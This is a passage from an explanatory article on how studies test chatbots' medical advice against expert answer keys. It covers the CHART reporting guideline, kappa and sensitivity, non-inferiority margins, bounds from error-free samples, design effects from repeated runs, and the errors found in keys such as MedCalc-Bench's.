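# Testing chatbot medical advice against expert answer keys: what agreement shows about reliability

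## How is a chatbot's medical advice checked against an expert key?

Chatbot health advice studies test how well general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer medical questions. Clinicians write most of these studies. Researchers put a set of questions to one or more chatbots and compare the replies with an answer key, a reference that experts have written or approved. The usual result is an agreement score, which is the share of replies that a scorer judges to match the key. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed the early literature and found 137 such studies by October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

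Whether a high agreement score is evidence that patients can rely on the advice depends on how the researchers chose the questions, whether the key is right, how often they asked the chatbot, and what patients do with the answers. A low score can also mislead, because a faulty key or an awkward prompt can make a good chatbot look bad.

### The parts of a study

Researchers first choose the questions. Some write them from clinical experience, and others take them from guidelines, professional societies' websites or patients' forum posts. Of the 137 early studies, 43 drew on expert opinion and 24 on guidelines, while 37 gave no source. A test that uses only common, general questions doesn't show how well a chatbot answers rare or ambiguous ones.

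The researchers then write the key, ideally before they see any replies. Many early studies had no written key. Huo and colleagues found that in 89 of the 137 studies (65%), the investigators judged replies by their own opinion without referring to a source, and only 21 (15%) used clinical practice guidelines.

The next step is the prompt, the exact text entered into the chatbot. Its phrasing, and any instruction about length or tone, can change the reply. A run is one submission of a question to one model in a fresh conversation. Chatbots generate text partly by chance, so a second run may produce a different reply, but most researchers do a single run. Only three of the 137 studies reported repeating queries as a check. A later study, *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Standalone Tool for Patient Education* (Yin, Riaz and colleagues, 2025), put 44 questions about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease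 (COPD, a long-term lung disease) to ChatGPT-4o three times each.

A small group of clinicians usually compares the chatbot's replies with the key, though sometimes a second language model does the marking. The researchers then turn the marks into a statistic, such as a percentage or an average, and draw a conclusion from it. For example, Yin and colleagues concluded from their 44 questions that ChatGPT-4o was not yet fit to educate patients on its own.

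### Kinds of answer key

Keys range from a single letter to several paragraphs of prose. The examples below are simple illustrations.

| Kind of key | Medical example | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exam letter | A question describes a toddler with a barking cough and noisy breathing, and offers five diagnoses. The key is C, croup. | Whether the chatbot chose C |
| Triage level | A vignette (a short written patient case) describes sudden weakness in one arm and slurred speech. The key is "emergency care now". | Whether the reply recommends the same urgency. "See your doctor this week" would be under-triage, advice less urgent than the case requires. |
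| Guideline or textbook passage | A patient asks for antibiotics for a common cold. The key is the passage that recommends against them. | Whether the reply gives the same recommendation |
| Expert's free text | A specialist writes two paragraphs on taking an epilepsy drug during pregnancy. | Whether the reply makes the same points and reaches the same conclusion |
| Rubric | A pregnant woman asks about boric acid for vaginal odor. The criteria are that the reply advises against it in pregnancy, warns that it is poisonous if swallowed, and suggests seeing a clinician. | Whether the reply meets each criterion |

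Some of the best-known early scores came from licensing exams. Yin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gilson and colleagues in which an early ChatGPT did well on questions from the United States exam. Those scores are for a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and for multiple-choice questions with one correct answer.

Free-text advice is harder to mark. When the key consists of guideline passages, researchers have to decide which passage answers each question, as in *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* (2026), where each of 20 questions has its own guideline source. They also have to define a match. Yin and colleagues gave a reply 1 point if it was correct and complete by the guidelines, 0.5 if it was generally correct but left out something important, and 0 if it contained errors or misleading content. Nine of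 the 44 replies earned 1 point and the other 35 earned 0.5. Agreement is therefore 20% if a match has to be complete, and 100% if it only has to be free of error.

### A typical case: bacterial vaginosis

*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (Miao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot advice on bacterial vaginosis, a common disturbance of the vaginal bacteria that can cause discharge and a fishy odor. Patients may be embarrassed to raise it with a doctor, which makes a chatbot attractive. Good advice has to allow for pregnancy, recurrence and the risks of particular drugs.

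The team based 158 candidate questions on guidelines, patient-education material and Google search trends, and kept 61 of them. No patients helped write or choose the questions. For each question, the team listed the elements a good reply should contain, such as a fact, a warning or advice to seek care. They relied on formal guidelines where these applied and on other evidence otherwise.

Between July 10 and 14, 2026, in Wuxi, China, two team members put each of the 61 questions once to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao, opening a new conversation each time. This produced 305 replies. Where a website displayed no stable model identifier, they recorded only the product name, so the results describe the five websites over those five days more than they describe specific models.

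Five senior gynecologists scored every reply independently. For each element of the key they gave 2 points for complete coverage, 1 for partial coverage and 0 if the reply left the element out or contradicted it. The score for a reply was then

points earned ÷ (2 × number of elements) × 100.

Most questions had only one to three elements. A question with two elements can score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and one vaguely worded warning lowers the score by 25 points. The gynecologists also marked each reply from 1 to 5 for general accuracy and classed it as safe or unsafe. ChatGPT's replies had a median accuracy mark of 5, the maximum, but averaged only 65% on the elements of the key. Doubao's had a median of 3 and averaged 53%.

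Of the 305 replies from the five chatbots, 31 (10.2%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe, and the gynecologists rated the concern as major in four. The rate of unsafe advice in actual use could be lower or higher, because the team chose questions for their clinical importance, including some where bad advice would be dangerous, rather than sampling the questions patients ask.

The scorers agreed closely. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.881 for safety. For the graded marks, intraclass correlation, a related measure for numerical ratings, ranged from 0.875 to 0.889. These figures are good evidence that the five gynecologists applied the instructions in the same way, but much weaker evidence that the marks were right. All five used the same manual and worked examples and had practiced on the same 25 pilot replies, so a mistake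 in the key would have misled them all and left kappa high. They could also see which chatbot had written each reply, so a shared good opinion of one brand would have raised its marks without causing any disagreement.

The team ran each question only once, so the data don't show how the chatbots would have answered a second time. The team also queried the chatbots on different dates, so differences between chatbots can't be separated from differences between days. Miao and colleagues call their study a snapshot of specific responses, "not stable or repeatable performance characteristics", and warn against reading the results as a ranking.

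*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) uses a common design. It tested five chatbots on 60 questions about painful nerve damage in diabetes, running each question once, and reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.874 for safety.

### The CHART reporting guideline

Miao and colleagues described their study's weaknesses so specifically partly because they used CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, to write it up. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, developed CHART after the review of 137 early studies revealed gaps in reporting. Only one of those studies fully described the model version, 54 gave the date of the queries, and 65 published the chatbots' replies in full. The researchers surveyed 531 people and convened a panel of 48 to produce a checklist of 12 items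 with 39 subitems. Six journals published the guideline simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting guidelines for health research.

Under CHART, authors should disclose:

- the name and version of the model and chatbot, the date of release or last update, and whether the model is open or proprietary, off the shelf or specially tuned;
- the full prompts, where they came from, who developed them and whether patients took part;
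- how, where and on what day they queried the chatbot, whether each prompt had its own chat session, and every reply;
- the reference standard that defines a successful answer, who did the scoring, and whether the scorers knew which chatbot they were marking;
- how they settled the sample size, their statistical methods, and any test of whether replies were reproducible;
- how replies differed from the reference standard, and what they found when they looked for harmful, biased or misleading ones;
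- funding, conflicts of interest, ethical approval, the study protocol and access to the data.

*Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) gives the reasons for many of these. Companies may update a model without announcing it, so "ChatGPT" alone does not identify what the researchers tested. Location matters because medical recommendations differ between places. Separate sessions matter because earlier messages can influence later replies.

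A fully disclosed study can still be unsound. Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a reporting guideline, not a tool for judging quality, and noted in 2025 that no such tool existed for these studies. An author can satisfy the checklist by stating that nobody repeated the queries. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* (July 2026), a study of irritable bowel syndrome, follows CHART and evaluates single replies. Even the sample entries that the CHART Collaborative invented to illustrate the checklist contain a contradiction, which a careful reader can catch only because both conflicting entries are included. In one, two surgeons think that a chatbot's wrong answer about appendicitis could have caused considerable harm, and in the next, the investigators report no potentially harmful replies.

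### Agreement, accuracy, repeatability, validity and reliability

Researchers use "reliability" to mean many different things. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged the reliability of medical answers. The term covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, and studies that used the same label sometimes defined it differently. Eight studies checked whether the chatbot gave a consistent answer when asked again, and 12 checked whether an answer could do harm.

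Agreement is the share of answers that a scorer judges to match the key, while accuracy is the share that are correct. The two are equal only if both the key and the scoring are right. If a key contains advice that a new guideline has overturned, a chatbot that gives the current advice loses marks, while one that gives the old advice gains them.

Repeatability is how consistently a system gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It can be high even when agreement is low. In the COPD study, ChatGPT-4o gave consistent replies across three runs for 41 of the 44 questions (93%), but only nine of the replies that the physicians scored were complete, so it was mostly repeating incomplete answers.

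A test is valid if it measures what people take its score to show. Yin and colleagues told ChatGPT-4o to keep each reply within 100 words, and they acknowledge that this may have contributed to the omissions. Their low figure therefore partly measures how much COPD advice fits into 100 words, and it may understate what the model would have told a patient who set no limit.

Reliable here means that people can depend on the chatbot for a stated use. A claim of reliability has to name the use, because the same chatbot might be reliable for explaining what a spirometry test involves but unreliable for telling a pregnant woman which medicine to take.

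### What a reader may conclude from a high score

People might make several claims based on a high agreement score, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. This answer matched the key. A reader needs the reply, the key and the rule for a match, and some assurance that the scorer applied the rule properly. Miao and colleagues have 305 observations at this level.

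2. The system usually matches the key. This takes repeated runs, and enough questions to represent the topic. It also takes a named model version, since the claim lapses when the company changes the model.

3. The key is right. Agreement between scorers cannot show this if they all used the same key. Better evidence would be a second group of experts who write their own key independently, or a check against current research. Some questions have no settled answer. Evidence on treating the partners of women with bacterial vaginosis is still changing, and there Miao and colleagues gave full credit only to replies that expressed the uncertainty.

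4. Whatever the key does not cover is harmless. A reply can contain every point in the key and add a dangerous one, which is an error of commission: it recommends something that the patient should not do or be given. It can also leave out something that the patient needs and the key's writers forgot, an error of omission. Somebody has to read the whole reply for harm. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with evidence summaries by medical information scientists, but its authors did not assess harm and left the chatbots' additional information for a later phase.

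5. The system does as well in use. Patients leave out symptoms, write in their own words and languages, ask follow-up questions and sometimes misunderstand the reply. A test with tidy single questions may flatter the chatbot, or may sell it short where a follow-up question would have brought out the missing warning. The evidence has to come from real users who bring their own questions and then decide what to do.

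6. Patients are safe. For this, researchers must find out what patients did after reading the advice and what happened to their health, and compare that with what would have happened without the chatbot. Such evidence is scarce. In *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (2026), a review of 42 studies, 33 measured accuracy, adherence to guidelines or agreement with a reference, while direct evidence about outcomes for patients was "extremely limited".

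## What does an agreement figure mean once chance, rare cases and sample size are counted?

Suppose researchers give a chatbot 200 vignettes, 20 of which are emergencies according to the answer key. The chatbot calls 12 of the cases emergencies, and 10 of those 12 match the key.

| | Key: emergency | Key: not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: emergency | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Chatbot: not an emergency | 10 | 178 | 188 |
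| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The chatbot matches the key on 188 of the 200 vignettes (10 of the 20 emergencies and 178 of the 180 others), so agreement is 94%. Even if every entry in the key is right, the chatbot misses half of the emergencies. Agreement can still be high because nine in ten vignettes are not emergencies, and a chatbot that never labeled a vignette an emergency would agree with the key 90% of the time.

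### Correcting for chance

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated sets of labels would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The expected figure comes from the totals in the table. The answer is "emergency" in 6% of cases for the chatbot and 10% for the key, so by chance both would be "emergency" in 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6% of cases. Both would be "not an emergency" in 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6%. Expected agreement is the sum, 85.2%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852), or about 0.59. For the chatbot that never says "emergency", observed and expected agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

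The statistician Martin Bland gives a similar example in a textbook section, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (2015). An observer who always answers "No" agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Bland also reproduces two published scales that give verbal labels to kappa values. A kappa of 0.59 is "moderate" on both, but he warns that such scales are only a guide and don't help much in judging what a figure means clinically.

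Kappa also has a margin of error. Its standard error is roughly √[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ (n × (1 − expected)²)], where n is the number of cases. For the 200 vignettes, the standard error is 0.11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.82. On one of the two scales, that interval runs from "fair" to "very good".

### Sensitivity for the dangerous category

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the chatbot recognizes. In the example, it recognizes 10 of the 20 emergencies, or 50%. Sensitivity can't be worked out from agreement or kappa, as a comparison of three imaginary chatbots on the same 200 vignettes shows.

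| Chatbot | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 10 of 20 | 2 | 94% | 0.59 |
| One that never says "emergency" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| A cautious one | 20 of 20 | 22 | 89% | 0.59 |

The cautious chatbot catches every emergency but has the lowest agreement of the three, and it has the same kappa as the chatbot that misses half the emergencies. Agreement and kappa both count a missed heart attack and an unnecessary trip to hospital as one disagreement each, so researchers need to report sensitivity separately. They should also report false alarms, because a chatbot could reach 100% sensitivity by sending everyone to hospital.

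Reporting sensitivity separately also shows how little data there is on the dangerous cases. Only 20 of the study's 200 vignettes are emergencies, so the 95% interval around its 50% sensitivity runs from about 30% to 70%. The researchers would need about 140 emergencies to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points.

Some tests include only one category. *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data* (Llorente de Pedro, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in Thinking mode on 30 dental cases in October 2025. Every patient had reversible pulpitis, an inflammation of the tooth's pulp that can heal without root canal treatment. The model gave the correct pulpal diagnosis in 96.6% of its answers. A program that always answered "reversible pulpitis" would have scored 100%, so the figure can't show whether the model distinguishes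 this condition from irreversible pulpitis, which needs different treatment.

### Why kappa falls when a category is rare

Kappa can be low even when two raters nearly always agree. Bland shows why with a simple model in which two observers each have the same chance q of judging any case correctly. If a share s of cases belongs to one of the two categories, then

kappa = s(1 − s) ÷ [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + s(1 − s)]

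Suppose two observers are each right 95% of the time and agree on 90.5% of cases, whatever the share of emergencies. Kappa is 0.81 if half of the cases are emergencies, 0.61 if one in ten is, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. It falls even though the observers are equally accurate throughout, because when emergencies are rare, chance agreement on the common category is so high that a few errors remove most of the possible agreement beyond chance.

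*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives an example with real ratings. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) when deciding whether to approve them for breeding. Both said yes to 52 eyes and no to one, and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the data to 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes left agreement at 88% but raised kappa to 0.77.

A low kappa may therefore reflect a rare category more than a poor chatbot. If researchers add emergencies to a test set, kappa will usually rise even though the chatbot hasn't changed, so kappas from sets with different mixes of cases are not comparable. A high kappa is more impressive when one category is rare. In the bacterial vaginosis study by Miao and colleagues, the five gynecologists reached a kappa of 0.881 on safety although only about a tenth of the replies were unsafe.

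*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several alternatives that statisticians have proposed, including Gwet's AC1, which stays close to the raw agreement when nearly all cases fall in one category. This removes the paradox but brings back the original problem, because a reader who saw only the AC1 score would think the chatbot that never answers "emergency" was excellent. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2a(1 − a), where a is the average of the two raters' shares of "emergency". For that chatbot, a is 0.05, so chance agreement is only 9.5% and AC1 is 0.89.

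### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

Triage usually has more than two levels, such as self-care, a routine appointment, same-day care and emergency care. Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, so it gives a chatbot no more credit for being one level out than for being three levels out. The psychologist Jacob Cohen dealt with this in *Weighted kappa* (1968). Each kind of disagreement gets a weight w, which is 0 for a match and grows with distance:

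weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) ÷ (sum of w × expected share)

Linear weights on a four-level scale are 1, 2 and 3 for answers one, two and three levels apart, and quadratic weights are the squares, 1, 4 and 9. The choice makes a large difference in a worked example in the teaching notes *Measurement in Health and Disease: Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa*, where family doctors and health visitors rated the physical health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. They gave the same rating 44% of the time. Kappa was 0.13 unweighted, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Since researchers could pick whichever figure they liked best, the notes advise them to define the weights in advance and to state them. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set the weights, but most people probably use their software's defaults, according to the notes.

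The default weights fit triage badly. With quadratic weights on four levels, an answer one level out keeps 89% of full credit. A chatbot would get that credit whether it recommended same-day care for a heart attack or sent a same-day case to the emergency department. The first error is under-triage and may be fatal, while the second mostly wastes time and money. Researchers can weight under-triage more heavily, but a weighted average can still hide a few dangerous misses, so sensitivity needs to be reported separately.

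### Correlation is not agreement

Some researchers report the correlation between a chatbot's ratings and the experts'. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. A chatbot that rated every case exactly one triage level too low would have a perfect correlation of 1 with the key but zero agreement.

The standard demonstration that two measurements can correlate strongly and still disagree comes from Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94, but the differences between paired readings showed that the small meter could be expected to read anywhere from 80 liters per minute below the large one to 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use.

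Bland and Altman also point out that correlation depends on the range of cases. A test that includes both colds and heart attacks will almost always produce a high correlation, because even a crude system can tell them apart. They recommend that researchers examine the differences between the two sets of measurements, and decide before the study how large a difference would be acceptable.

### "No significant difference from experts"

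A small study will often miss a large difference, so finding no statistically significant difference between a chatbot and doctors doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as the doctors.

Suppose doctors and a chatbot answer the same 60 questions. The doctors get 54 right (90%) and the chatbot 48 (80%). On ten questions only the doctors are right, and on four only the chatbot is. The 10-point gap is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 22 points worse than the doctors to 2 points better. The data are therefore compatible with a chatbot that gets one question in five wrong where doctors would have been right.

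*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points. It used to be common to mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a non-significant test for a difference.

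A non-inferiority test is more suitable because it checks whether researchers can rule out that the chatbot is worse than the doctors by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and says that researchers must specify and justify it beforehand. If the margin is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the chatbot's score minus the doctors' score must lie above −5.

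In the example, the interval reaches down to −22, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot is non-inferior. The interval also includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot is worse either. The result is inconclusive, and the study needs more questions. If the chatbot and the doctors were in fact equally accurate and disagreed as often as they do here, the researchers would need about 730 questions for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

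Passing such a test means only that the chatbot is not worse by more than the margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* notes that in a very large study, a treatment can be demonstrably worse than the standard one and still count as non-inferior. For example, a chatbot whose interval ran from −4 to −1 points would pass with a margin of 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of error. A margin of five points may be tolerable for general information about a condition but far too wide for emergencies, which need their own stricter margin and enough cases to test it.

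### What a clean record proves

Suppose scorers read a chatbot's replies to 60 questions and find none unsafe. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion p, √[p(1 − p)/n], then gives zero, which wrongly implies that 60 replies are enough to rule out unsafe ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize the use of this formula in small tests of language models. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which remain sensible when p is at or near 0 or 1. If a chatbot catches all 20 emergencies in a test, either method gives an interval of about 84% to 100% for its true sensitivity.

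For a record with no failures at all there is a shortcut. If the true rate of unsafe answers is r, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

upper 95% bound = 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for series of more than 30 cases. Sixty safe answers out of 60 give a bound of 5%. A chatbot that gave unsafe advice one time in 20 would still have nearly a 5% chance of answering all 60 questions safely. Three hundred safe answers without an unsafe one lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 lower it to one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answered 100,000 health questions a day could give 100 unsafe answers.

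The true rate may be much lower than this upper limit. Finding no errors in a small test is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, but it doesn't suggest that the chatbot is dangerous.

The rule also assumes the scorers would have noticed an unsafe answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for adverse events when a study reports none. If scorers recognize only half of the unsafe answers, the bound doubles, and 60 apparently safe answers are compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 10%. Finally, the rule assumes that the n answers are independent and that the questions are typical of those people will ask.

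### When 500 answers are worth 78

Answers to the same question are not independent. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so the tenth run adds much less information than a new question would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the answers to one question are. ρ is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they always get the same mark. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect.

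Suppose researchers ask 50 questions 10 times each and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 500 answers give about as much information as 78 independent ones. Repeating the same 50 questions more often would add little, because the effective number of answers can never exceed 50 ÷ 0.6, or about 83.

If all 500 answers are safe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% if the answers are independent, but 3.8% with an effective sample of 78. Since nobody can estimate ρ for unsafe answers when there have been none, the cautious choice is to count only the 50 questions, which gives a bound of 6%.

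A ρ of 0.6 is realistic, at least in programming. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) put 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each under two prompts in March and April 2026. They measured ρ between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, the models got the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, on 80% of the problems. Error bars that treated the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Medical advice may behave differently, but researchers can estimate ρ by running their own questions two or three times.

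In the dental study, Llorente de Pedro and colleagues calculated that they needed 864 observations for a margin of error of 2 points, so they ran 30 cases 30 times each and treated the 900 answers as independent. They reported 97.1% accuracy at identifying the diseased tooth, with an interval of 96.0% to 98.2%. Of the model's 26 errors on this question, 23 were in a single case. Calculated from the published results for each case, the design effect is about 21, so the 900 answers are worth about 43 independent ones. The model was right in most runs for 29 of the 30 cases, and the Wilson interval for 29 out of 30 is 83% to 99%. The reported accuracy may be right, but the study can't support such a narrow interval.

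Researchers often write one vignette and then vary the wording or the patient's age or sex. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much such variants reduce the precision of a score on a mathematics test. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants of each of 10 templates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. A medical study with ten variants of each vignette should therefore report the number of original vignettes along with the number of questions, and group the variants of each vignette when calculating its intervals.

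The same scorer may also mark all the answers. If that scorer is a language model, its biases and the wording of its instructions shift every mark in the same direction, and adding questions doesn't average out the error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined model-based marking of safety and political ideology and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for these effects.

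## How far can the expert key itself be trusted?

The calculations so far treat every entry in the answer key as correct, but real keys have faults that each need a different remedy. An entry may be wrong or out of date, allow only one answer where several are acceptable, or hide a disagreement among experts.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found many wrong entries in the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. One entry used a physiologically impossible albumin value, probably because the software that built the key had taken the hemoglobin result instead. Elsewhere, faulty code double-counted one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

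An entry in the answer key can be correct when it is written and later become outdated. For example, doctors convert a daily dose of methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine to judge the risk of overdose. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg by 12, but under the current guideline they multiply by 4.7. For a patient on 80 mg a day, the old rule gives 960 mg of morphine and the new one gives 376 mg. Some states still appear to follow the old rule, so the expected answer can depend on the place as well as the date.

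Other questions have several acceptable answers. Many of the MedCalc-Bench notes follow a patient for weeks, but the question doesn't say whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Faults of this kind can account for many of a model's apparent errors. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that judge whether a research article supports a claim. Reviewers examined 200 answers that disagreed with the key and decided that in 139 of them the answer was acceptable or the claim was defective. The models were the team's own, which calls for some caution, but two reviewers examined every case independently before settling on a verdict.

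A key hides disagreement among experts when it reduces their opinions to a single score. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 out of 5 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither of them gave.

Basing the key on a clinical guideline helps, but guidelines contain errors. Jin and colleagues used one of their models to compare about 57,000 guideline statements with the abstracts of the articles cited for them. The model flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Reviewers checked 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed that 32 did contradict it. More than half of those 32 concerned whether a treatment works. Such a statement may still be true, but the cited article doesn't support it.

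### The arithmetic of an imperfect key

Suppose that every question has two possible answers. Let a be the system's accuracy and c the key's accuracy. If their errors are independent, then

observed agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

The first term is the share of questions that the chatbot and the key both get right, and the second is the share that both get wrong, where they match because each question has only one wrong answer. With a = 0.95 and c = 0.92, agreement is 0.874 + 0.004, or about 88%. A perfect system would score 92%, because it would lose a mark for every error in the key. With more than two options, agreement is slightly lower for an imperfect system, since two wrong answers may differ.

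An imperfect key also makes systems look more alike. With c = 0.92, a 10-point difference in accuracy between two systems becomes an 8.4-point difference in their scores.

Researchers who know c can work backward to the system's accuracy:

a = (observed agreement − (1 − c)) ÷ (2c − 1)

Evaluators rarely have a good estimate of how accurate the answer key is, and the chatbot's estimated accuracy depends heavily on it. An 88% agreement rate implies that the chatbot is 92% accurate if the key is 95% right, and 97.5% accurate if the key is 90% right.

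If the key and the system make the same mistakes, the score goes up instead. Suppose again that the key is 95% accurate and the system 92%, and that the system repeats every wrong answer in the key. Both are then right on 92% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%, so agreement is 97%, higher than the system's true accuracy. If the two never err on the same question, agreement falls to 87%, and partial overlap gives scores in between. A score above the key's accuracy always means that the system has repeated some of the key's errors.

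The key and the chatbot can share errors because a language model helped to write the key, or because the experts and the chatbot relied on the same outdated source. A rule for checking the key can also introduce shared errors. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, adopted physicians' corrections only if at least two of three models supported them, and dropped 1,600 candidate questions that failed this vote. The rule filters out careless corrections, but also any case in which the physician noticed something the models had missed.

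### What happened when researchers corrected a key

MedCalc-Bench has 1,047 test questions covering 55 medical scores. Its makers used GPT-3.5 to match patients' notes with scores, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and their own code to calculate the answers.

Ye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro between June and October 2025 to look for suspect entries in two ways. One was an audit, in which the model read each note with the key's answer and its derivation, and could search the web for the scoring rules. The researchers ran the audit five times per question and flagged an entry if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. They flagged 279 entries (26.6%).

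For the recalculation, the researchers gave the model only the note and the question, so the old answer could not influence the result. They again ran it five times and generally required four matching results. Of the 887 new answers, 220 differed from the old ones by more than 5%, and another 66 were that the score could not be calculated from the note. These 286 disputed entries make up 27.3% of the test. The figure could be too low, because the runs did not agree on the remaining 160 questions, which are probably the hardest.

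Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the disputed answers, one physician per question, without seeing either version of the key. Their answers matched the new key on 37 of the 50 (74%) and the original key on 10 (20%). The 20% covers only disputed entries, so it is weak evidence of the original key's overall accuracy. If the physicians were right, the new key was also wrong on about a quarter of these hard cases, but nobody checked the physicians' answers, which could also contain mistakes.

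In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected one. Most of this rise is probably real, because on the disputed entries the new key's rate of agreement with physicians was 54 points higher than the old key's. If that difference held for all 286 disputed entries, a model that always agreed with the physicians would gain about 17 points across the 887 questions. Some of the rise may also come from shared errors. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way, and any other model with the same misreading would gain marks for it.

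A faulty key does further damage if developers train a model on it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had checked. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%.

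Keys for exam questions seem to be better. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna, on 3,076 medical questions, most of them from exams. None of the models matched the key on 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. Either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, and for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. Removing these 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

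No clinician settled those cases. The check covered questions that the models missed or disagreed on, and left out the 1,448 on which all twelve models matched the key. Any error the models share with the key would be among those 1,448, so a check that starts from disagreement finds errors in the key that lower scores but overlooks those that raise them.

Errors also cluster in certain types of question. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test on hospital records, an emergency physician found that all 31 reference answers about changes were wrong, because software had confused drugs ordered in hospital with those prescribed at discharge. Errors in the key also caused 63% of the cases in which the automatic scorer wrongly rejected an answer. A key that is mostly right can be useless for one category of question, so researchers should check a sample from each category.

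### Why physicians disagree about the same answer

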